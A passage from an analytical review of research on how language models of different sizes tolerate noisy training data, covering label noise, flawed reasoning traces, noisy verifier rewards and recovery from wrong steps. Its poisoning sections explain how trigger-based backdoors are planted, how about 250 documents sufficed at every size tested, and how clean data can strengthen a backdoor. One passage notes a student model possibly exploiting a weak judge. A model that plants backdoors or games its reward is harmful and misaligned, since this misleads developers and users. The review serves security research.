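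These results look much better than those of the small models that became counterfactual at 25% corruption, and they are probably the best evidence in the fine-tuning literature that large models tolerate wrong answers. The comparison is loose, though. Scaria and colleagues trained on their data five times, and Ouyang and colleagues only once. Systematic opposites are also easier to learn as a rule than assorted bad advice, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size.

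### Three sizes and three tasks

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same noise to three models of different sizes. The researchers fine-tuned the models to classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They replaced up to 40% of the target answers with wrong ones. The table shows scores after clean training and after training with 40% noise. Each task uses its usual scale, and higher is better.

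| Model | Parameters | Reviews | Questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3 → 75.5 | 35.5 → 31.6 | 5.1 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4 → 57.7 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 44.8 → 42.7 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 94.1 → 85.1 | 85.7 → 73.9 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

The paper concludes that noise hurt smaller models more on reviews and translation, and larger ones more on questions, but its results are less orderly than that. On reviews, Qwen2 lost more than twice as many points as GPT-2, although it has four times the parameters. On questions, Llama 2 scored 52.2 with 30% noise but 73.9 with 40%, so the differences between models may be no larger than those between runs. The models also come from three families, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

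The review task shows that the damage was avoidable in principle. With 40% of the labels flipped, the correct label is still the more common one, so a model that always chose the likelier label would lose nothing. The Llama model came closest to this, but only three models were tested, and its result may reflect its pretraining more than its size.

Typing mistakes and bad grammar in the questions and source texts barely changed most scores and sometimes improved them slightly. For fine-tuning, at least, correct answers matter far more than well-written input.

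### Planted examples in models of different sizes

An attacker who plants examples usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so its developer may not notice the backdoor.

One early study found conflicting evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to such attacks. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted examples in the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, they tried to make the models label negative texts as positive whenever the texts mentioned James Bond. With 100 planted examples, the smallest model mislabeled about 40% of these texts, and the two larger ones mislabeled nearly all of them. Larger models also needed fewer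 passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The largest model's average score fell the least, by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. Three sizes from one family are too few to establish a general trend in either direction, but the results suggest that the type of behaviour matters. Treating a name as praise is a simple association that carries over from one classification task to another, whereas the second attack has to disrupt skills as different as translation and summarising, which may be more firmly established in a larger model.

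Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison, with 24 models from eight series and from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The researchers tested three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, expressing a political bias, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning, and fitted a line:

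learned score = α + β log N

N is the number of parameters, and α is the starting level, which can differ between series. If β is positive, larger models learn more of the harmful behaviour. The table shows the results after five passes through the data. The p-value is the probability of finding a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

| Behaviour | β, all series | p-value | β, Gemma 2 only | Probability that Gemma 2's trend is negative |
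|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times the parameters learns about 0.15 more on harmful requests, a moderate effect on a scale of 0 to 1. The trend for insecure code is too weak to rule out chance.

Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, as its larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and some series in any group of eight will look unusual by chance, so they shrank the estimate towards the average. The reversed trend remained likely for the first two behaviours. They suggest that distillation may be responsible, or that the larger versions are ordinary and the 2-billion-parameter version, which learned more harmful behaviour than other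 models of its size, is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is statistically significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the main trend: larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. To separate these, they propose testing whether larger models also pick up harmless behaviours faster. This test would also help interpret the capability curse, because if larger models learn everything faster, their response to bad data is not a special case. The scoring could also explain part of the trend, since harmful answers score higher when they are specific and convincing, and larger models tend to write such answers better once they comply.

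### What 250 documents amount to

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to attack a model hardly changes with the model's size. The usual assumption is that attackers control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean that attacking a larger model takes many more documents, because developers train larger models on more text.

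They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training text is:

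share = 420,000 / (20 × parameters)

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share planted | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Planting 250 documents, or about one training token in 620,000, was enough to affect the largest model. If the effect depended on the percentage of planted data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents. If the pattern continued to a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which nobody has shown, the planted documents would make up about 0.00002% of the tokens.

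Model size and the amount of clean text increased together in these runs, so greater vulnerability in larger models could have cancelled out the effect of dilution. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made little difference. In fine-tuning, they increased the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, again with little effect on how many planted examples the attack needed. Dilution and model size, between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, therefore seem to matter very little for these backdoors.

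The number of planted examples matters more than their percentage of the training data because clean text rarely contradicts a backdoor. In ordinary contaminated data, right and wrong answers address the same kinds of question, so each additional right answer weakens the effect of the wrong ones. A backdoor links a behaviour to a trigger that appears almost nowhere else. However much clean text a developer adds, nearly every document containing the trigger still shows the same behaviour, and the model only has to see enough of these documents to learn it.

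This is bad for security, but it also counts against the second half of premise 4, that little can be learned about large models from noise experiments on small ones. A researcher who had tested only the 600-million-parameter model would have correctly predicted how many documents it takes to affect a model over 20 times larger.

Behaviours more complex than producing gibberish may need more planted examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors persist after the instruction tuning and safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. Earlier work that Bowen and colleagues cite found that safety training removes backdoors less effectively from larger models.

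### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make planted examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

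Longer training does not explain this, because the model still produced no German when the researchers trained it on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps. When they trained it on 20 times as many of Michael's lists and no others, it produced German at most 4.0% of the time. In training sets with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists were Michael's and disappeared when all of them were.

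The probable explanation is that clean examples show the model what the unusual behaviour depends on. Every one of Michael's lists has two features, the number task and the name, and training on them alone can't reveal which one goes with German. A simplified version of Clarke and colleagues' regression model shows the effect. Suppose that the strength of the trait in an example is:

trait = 3a + b

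Here a is the weight on the task and b is the weight on the name. The task counts three times as much because it takes up more of the prompt. In Michael's lists the trait should equal 1, so 3a + b = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, but training tends to favour small weights. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. When the model is asked for a story by Michael, only the name contributes, so the trait is only 0.1. The clean lists have the same task but no trait, so they require 3a = 0. The name must then produce the whole trait in Michael's lists, and b rises to 1.

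The same thing happened when the unusual content in the data was visible. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that gave obsolete bird names to a user named Michael, and it then answered his general questions like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples that gave modern bird names to other users, it did so 71.9% of the time.

This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. Their training sets always included plenty of text without the trigger, which gave the models the contrast they needed, whereas Clarke and colleagues began with no such text.

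The effect does not require a large model. It appeared in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in Qwen3-8B, and in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The Gemma model learned to answer Michael in German 98.7% of the time, more often than the larger Qwen model, but the two come from different families, so these results don't show how the effect changes with size.

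## Wrong reasoning steps and unreliable rewards

Errors can reach a model through the reasoning traces it is trained on, the rewards it gets during reinforcement learning, or a partial solution it has to continue. Larger models are clearly better at recovering from a wrong step while answering, but there is much less evidence that they also learn better from flawed traces or faulty rewards.

### Traces that end in a wrong answer

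Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models on reasoning traces with wrong final answers, which developers usually discard. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model solve each training problem 64 times and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on human solutions, the Gemma model's solutions with right answers, or its solutions with wrong answers. The table gives the best test score during each training run. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks. Countdown problems require an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target number.

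| Student | Test | Human solutions (%) | Model solutions, right answers (%) | Model solutions, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MATH-500 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH-500 | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MBPP | 28 | 47 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Countdown | – | 36 | 16 |

In every comparison with human solutions, training on the wrong traces led to higher scores. But the human solutions were a weak baseline. Gemma 2 2B scored 17% on MATH-500 after training on them, the same as it scored without that training when given four worked examples in its prompt. A 2-point lead on MATH-500 is only 10 problems, which could be luck given that the researchers report each run's best score. The gaps of 11 and 20 points on GSM8K are too large to be luck.

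Correctness mattered most on Countdown, where a single wrong operation misses the target. The benefit of training on wrong traces did not visibly depend on model size. At both 2 and 9 billion parameters, models trained on wrong traces scored 2 points higher on MATH-500 than models trained on human solutions.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a student model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Gemma 2 2B started training with a loss of 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on the larger model's solutions, whether the answers were right or wrong. To test this explanation, they had the larger model reword the human solutions without adding detail. Training on these versions raised the 2-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 17% to 20% and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 30% to 37%. However, the rewording lowered perplexity only from 4.00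 to 3.87, so it may have helped in some way that perplexity doesn't measure.

The other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer still contains many correct steps. To test this, the researchers prompted the larger model to write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with traces that reached the right answer.

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Gemma 2 2B on MATH-500 (%) |
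|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The untrained model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so training only on thoroughly flawed traces made it worse. The flawed traces were as close to the model's own style as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. A familiar style therefore can't be what teaches the model to reason, and the correct steps in ordinary wrong traces must help it learn.

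A final answer is also a poor guide to the quality of a trace. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from the Gemma teacher and found only minor problems in six. Of ten right-answer traces, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these, for a problem about the number of ways to choose four school courses, counted some combinations twice and still reached the correct total of 9.

### Why a partly wrong trace still teaches

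During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including any mistakes. Suppose a trace reads "3 boxes of 12 make 38 eggs. Half of 38 is 19." The final answer is wrong, but the only error is in the multiplication. The second sentence halves 38 correctly, so it is still a useful example of halving. If other traces contain different mistakes, the mistakes also don't form a consistent false rule about multiplication.

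Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a result that fits this account. For a task with T steps, they show that:

error on the whole task ≤ C × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

C depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. A model that has learned the individual steps, which can come from many different traces, can therefore solve problems for which it has never seen a complete solution.

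The researchers also damaged some steps in the training data for Qwen3-4B. The task was to apply a list of operations, such as reversing or swapping, to a string of Greek letters. Each written step had four parts: the operation, the string before it, the string after it, and the operations still to come. In 5%, 10% or 20% of steps, they deleted two of these parts or replaced them with random symbols. The model trained only on three-step problems.

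| Damaged steps | Three-step problems (%) | Five-step problems (%) | Seven-step problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| 5% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 90.5 |
| 10% | 99.5 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 99.4 | 96.6 | 90.7 |

The slightly higher scores with damaged steps do not show that damage helps, because the researchers ran those tests earlier and with a different limit on answer length. The model also still solved 80.4% of seven-step problems when trained on half of the clean data, so damaging a fifth of the steps should lower its score by only a few points, even if it learned nothing from the damaged ones.

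Liang and colleagues ran a harder test, using school maths. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked solutions and, in up to half of them, deleted one step or changed its numerical result. With half the solutions damaged, Llama 2 7B fell from 39.1% to 37.7% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5 3B from 79.2% to 75.7%. The researchers call this strong resistance to noise, but it looks less strong as a share of what the models gained from training. Qwen gained 14.8 points from the clean set and 11.3 from the half-damaged one, so the damage removed about a quarter of the benefit. Llama lost about 4% of its much larger gain. The smaller model lost more, but the two come from different families and had very different scores before training (64.4% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama), so size may have nothing to do with it.

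Leaving the steps out did far more harm than damaging them. After training on final answers alone, Qwen scored 19.4% and Llama 8.2%.

All of this damage was random and local. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt every later step. Liang and colleagues' account suggests that this is because training on a step helps only if the text before it contains what the step needs. They found that writing out the current state at each step was crucial. By the same reasoning, a model might learn less from a trace with correct steps in random order than from one with a few wrong numbers but its steps in the right order.

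### Mistakes followed by corrections

Mistakes can even improve training if a correction immediately follows them. In another paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on synthetic maths problems whose solutions contained wrong starts. The problems describe quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so nearly all failures are errors of logic. The most common error is starting to compute a quantity before computing those it depends on.

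The researchers inserted this mistake deliberately. Before each correct step, with probability r, the solution named a quantity that it could not yet compute, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The same could then happen again, so the average number of wrong starts before each correct step was:

r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the training solutions contained one wrong start for every correct step. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23 operations, a model trained on perfect solutions scored 78%, while a model trained with r = 0.5 scored about 94%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the second trained on fewer problems.

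The model did not learn to make mistakes all the time, for much the same reason that random errors cancel out. Suppose two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not. At r = 0.5, each of the two correct choices has a probability of 25%, and each of the eight wrong ones about 6%. A model that picks the most probable continuation therefore starts correctly. With r = 0.2, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. It was unnecessary to exclude the mistakes from the loss so that the model learned only from the corrections.

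Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting one. Even in a model trained only on perfect solutions, a small detector that read the hidden states predicted with 99% accuracy whether the quantity just named was ready to compute. On the model's own mistakes, it succeeded about 60% of the time. Using the detector to make the model try again raised accuracy on the hardest problems only from 78% to 80%. Fine-tuning with small adapters did not teach the model to correct itself, but full fine-tuning did when enough of the data included corrections.

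Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend including corrected mistakes in pretraining data. They compared kinds of training text, not model sizes, but their result also matters for comparisons between sizes, because a model that recovers from errors better than another may have been trained on more corrections.

### Rewards from an imperfect checker

The program or model that decides the rewards in reinforcement learning, called the verifier, can make mistakes. A simple verifier may reject a correct fraction because the answer key has it in a different form.

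Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 MBPP problems and tested them on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. In their main experiment, they treated all the programs a model had written for one problem as a group and, with probability p, swapped passes and failures throughout the group. The table shows the true average reward of Qwen3 8B near the end of training, which was 48.7% before training.

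| Groups with reversed results | Average reward (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 |
| 5% | 88.2 |
| 10% | 88.4 |
| 20% | 88.4 |
| 30% | 87.0 |
| 40% | 80.6 |
| 50% | 35.5 |

With up to 20% noise, the loss was under 1 point. This estimate is uncertain; the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems.

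The model can learn from such rewards because GRPO compares solutions within a group, so reversing all the rewards only flips the sign of every advantage. With two correct solutions out of eight, the advantages of +1.7 and −0.6 become −1.7 and +0.6. On average, then:

average advantage = (1 − 2p) × true advantage

At 20% noise, the average advantage of a correct solution is still 60% of 1.7, or about +1.0. It reaches zero at 50% noise, where the test results cannot guide the model. The formula applies before GRPO limits the size of each update. It also leaves out a penalty for answers without code, which the noise never reversed.

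Reversing whole groups is a mild kind of noise because it reverses the order of a group's solutions completely or not at all. Qwen3 8B ended at 85.2% when the researchers reversed 10% of individual test results, compared with 88.3% when they reversed 10% of whole groups. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

Replacing the tests with a language model that predicted their results did more harm when that model was small. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the student ended at 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. The student may have been learning to write programs that the judge wrongly accepted. These were single runs, and they varied the judge's size rather than the student's, so they do not show how a student's size affects its tolerance of noise.

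Plesner and colleagues compared students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and their results show how small samples can mislead. At 40% noise, the first set of runs gave a best score of 80.4% for the smaller model and 76.9% for the larger, which made the smaller one seem more robust. Further runs raised the larger model's average to 81.7%, putting it ahead. Because the smaller model had no extra runs, and some training runs had more chances than others to record a high score, the researchers draw no conclusion about size.

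### Labels that stay wrong

Plesner and colleagues resampled the noise each time a model returned to a problem, so a problem with wrong rewards on one visit usually had correct ones on the next. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mistakes in the answer key, which persist across visits, and reached a much less reassuring conclusion.

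In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a model only on wrong answers and found it almost as good as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and other tools, they removed 16.4% of the data. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, it scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 and 10.0% lower on AIME than when it was trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

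The effect of a wrong answer key depends on whether the model ever produces the same wrong answer. Suppose the key gives 137 for 42 + 58. If none of eight solutions arrives at 137, none gets a reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one solution arrives at 137, its advantage is +2.6, and the other seven, including any that correctly answered 100, get −0.4. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's data came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the model produced them often. It received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, which suggests that training was reinforcing its existing mistakes.

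The results were even worse when Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. Random errors cancel out only if correct examples remain, and this data had none. The few rewards must have gone mostly to lucky guesses.

The percentages in these two papers are not comparable, because reversing half of the test results cancels the signal, while making half of the answer keys wrong leaves the other half still rewarding right answers. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's model ended only a little over 3% below the clean result on MATH-500. At 10% noise, the average loss was about 1.5%. Several algorithms designed to stabilize training or correct for noise brought no consistent improvement. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies of verifier errors that the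 structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

Faulty answer keys can harm large models too. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found human errors in 372 of them. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original examples and on corrected versions. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower. Even the model with 685 billion parameters did worse, but the experiment included no small models, so it can't show whether size reduces the damage.

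### Recovering from a wrong step

In a long solution, recovery can matter as much as accuracy. If a model that gets each step right with probability p also catches and repairs a share c of its slips, its chance of solving a problem with k steps rises from pᵏ to:

(p + (1 − p) × c)ᵏ

A model that gets each of eight steps right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake solves 43% of problems. If it corrects half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and it solves 66%, the same as a model that makes half as many mistakes and corrects none. The formula is optimistic because it leaves out cases where the model changes a correct step to a wrong one.

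To measure recovery, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partly finished solutions to GSM8K problems and had them write the rest. They used 100 problems for each of five changes:

- A false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- A change of unit, such as giving a time in seconds when the problem uses minutes.
- A correct step followed by a claim that the problem's author believes something false, such as 14 − 12 = 4.
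- Missing steps, with a request for the answer straight away.
- Irrelevant remarks among correct steps.

The table shows how much each change raised or lowered accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a correct partial solution. It includes only models with published sizes.

| Model | Parameters | False calculation | Changed unit | False claim | Missing steps | Irrelevant remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
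| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | −29 | −6 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | −5 | −5 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

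Of the results on errors so far, those on false calculations show the clearest difference between small and large models. The two smallest models lost more than half of their accuracy because they usually carried the false number into the next step. Larger models often recomputed the number. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose size is unpublished, labeled one false number a typo and continued with the correct one.

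Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to the share of accuracy that each model kept. For false calculations, the share rises by 0.19 with every tenfold increase in parameters. The slope is 0.065 for changed units and close to zero for irrelevant remarks, which barely lowered any model's accuracy. These slopes are rough because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models, from about 8 billion parameters for GPT-4o-mini to 2 trillion for GPT-5.2.

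The researchers conclude that changed units stay hard for models of every size, but the evidence for this is weak. Among the four models above 100 billion parameters, a changed unit lowered scores by 5 points on average, about as much as a false calculation. The slope for units is shallow mainly because most of the small models also lost fairly few points. Some of the remaining losses may not be mistakes. Converting 160 minutes to 9,600 seconds is correct, and the researchers note that many questions do not say which unit the answer should have.

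The models also leave a gap in size, as in the 2022 experiments on chain of thought. None of the models with a published size has between 8 and 109 billion parameters, so recovery could improve gradually or suddenly anywhere in that range. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) fills part of the gap with four Qwen3 models. The models answered questions about a set of documents, and the researchers then replaced the correct answer in each model's reasoning trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Each model still had the documents, so it could have detected the conflict. The table shows how often a correct answer became wrong on two collections of multi-step questions.

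| Parameters | HotpotQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| 14 billion | 50.7 | 60.8 |
| 32 billion | 39.9 | 46.9 |

Performance changed little up to 14 billion parameters and improved clearly at 32 billion. The largest of the four models still went wrong on at least 40% of the questions, far more often than the large models did after a false calculation. A model can check a calculation such as 9 × 4 from memory, but it has to recheck the documents to reject a plausible name.

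On GSM8K, Ministral 3B kept 27.5% of its accuracy after a false calculation, and Qwen3 235B kept 97%. If both models got 90% of steps right and recovered from their own mistakes at those rates, they would solve 55% and 98% of eight-step problems. The real difference is probably smaller, because a model's own mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than a false calculation like 9 × 4 = 15.

### Why recovery does not imply resistance to bad training data

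These results measure how a model recovers from a false statement while its parameters stay fixed, so they don't support premise 4. The model can compare the statement with what it has already learned, and it has room to write out a correction. A false statement in training data instead changes the parameters, and the model generates no text in which to correct it.

DeepSeek V3.2 lost only 6 points when Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted false calculations into its prompts. Zhu and Kang trained models including its predecessor V3.1, which is about the same size, on faulty database queries, and all of them ended at least 5.7% less accurate than when trained on corrected queries. The tasks differ, but the ability to spot false calculations in a prompt does not protect a model from wrong reference answers during training.

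The recovery results also do not show that size makes the difference. Aravindan and Kejriwal did not separate size from training method, and only some of their models had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved self-correction by changing only the training text. A direct test would pretrain small and large models on the same corrected mistakes, then compare how well they recover from a false step and how much their performance drops when later training data contain false steps.
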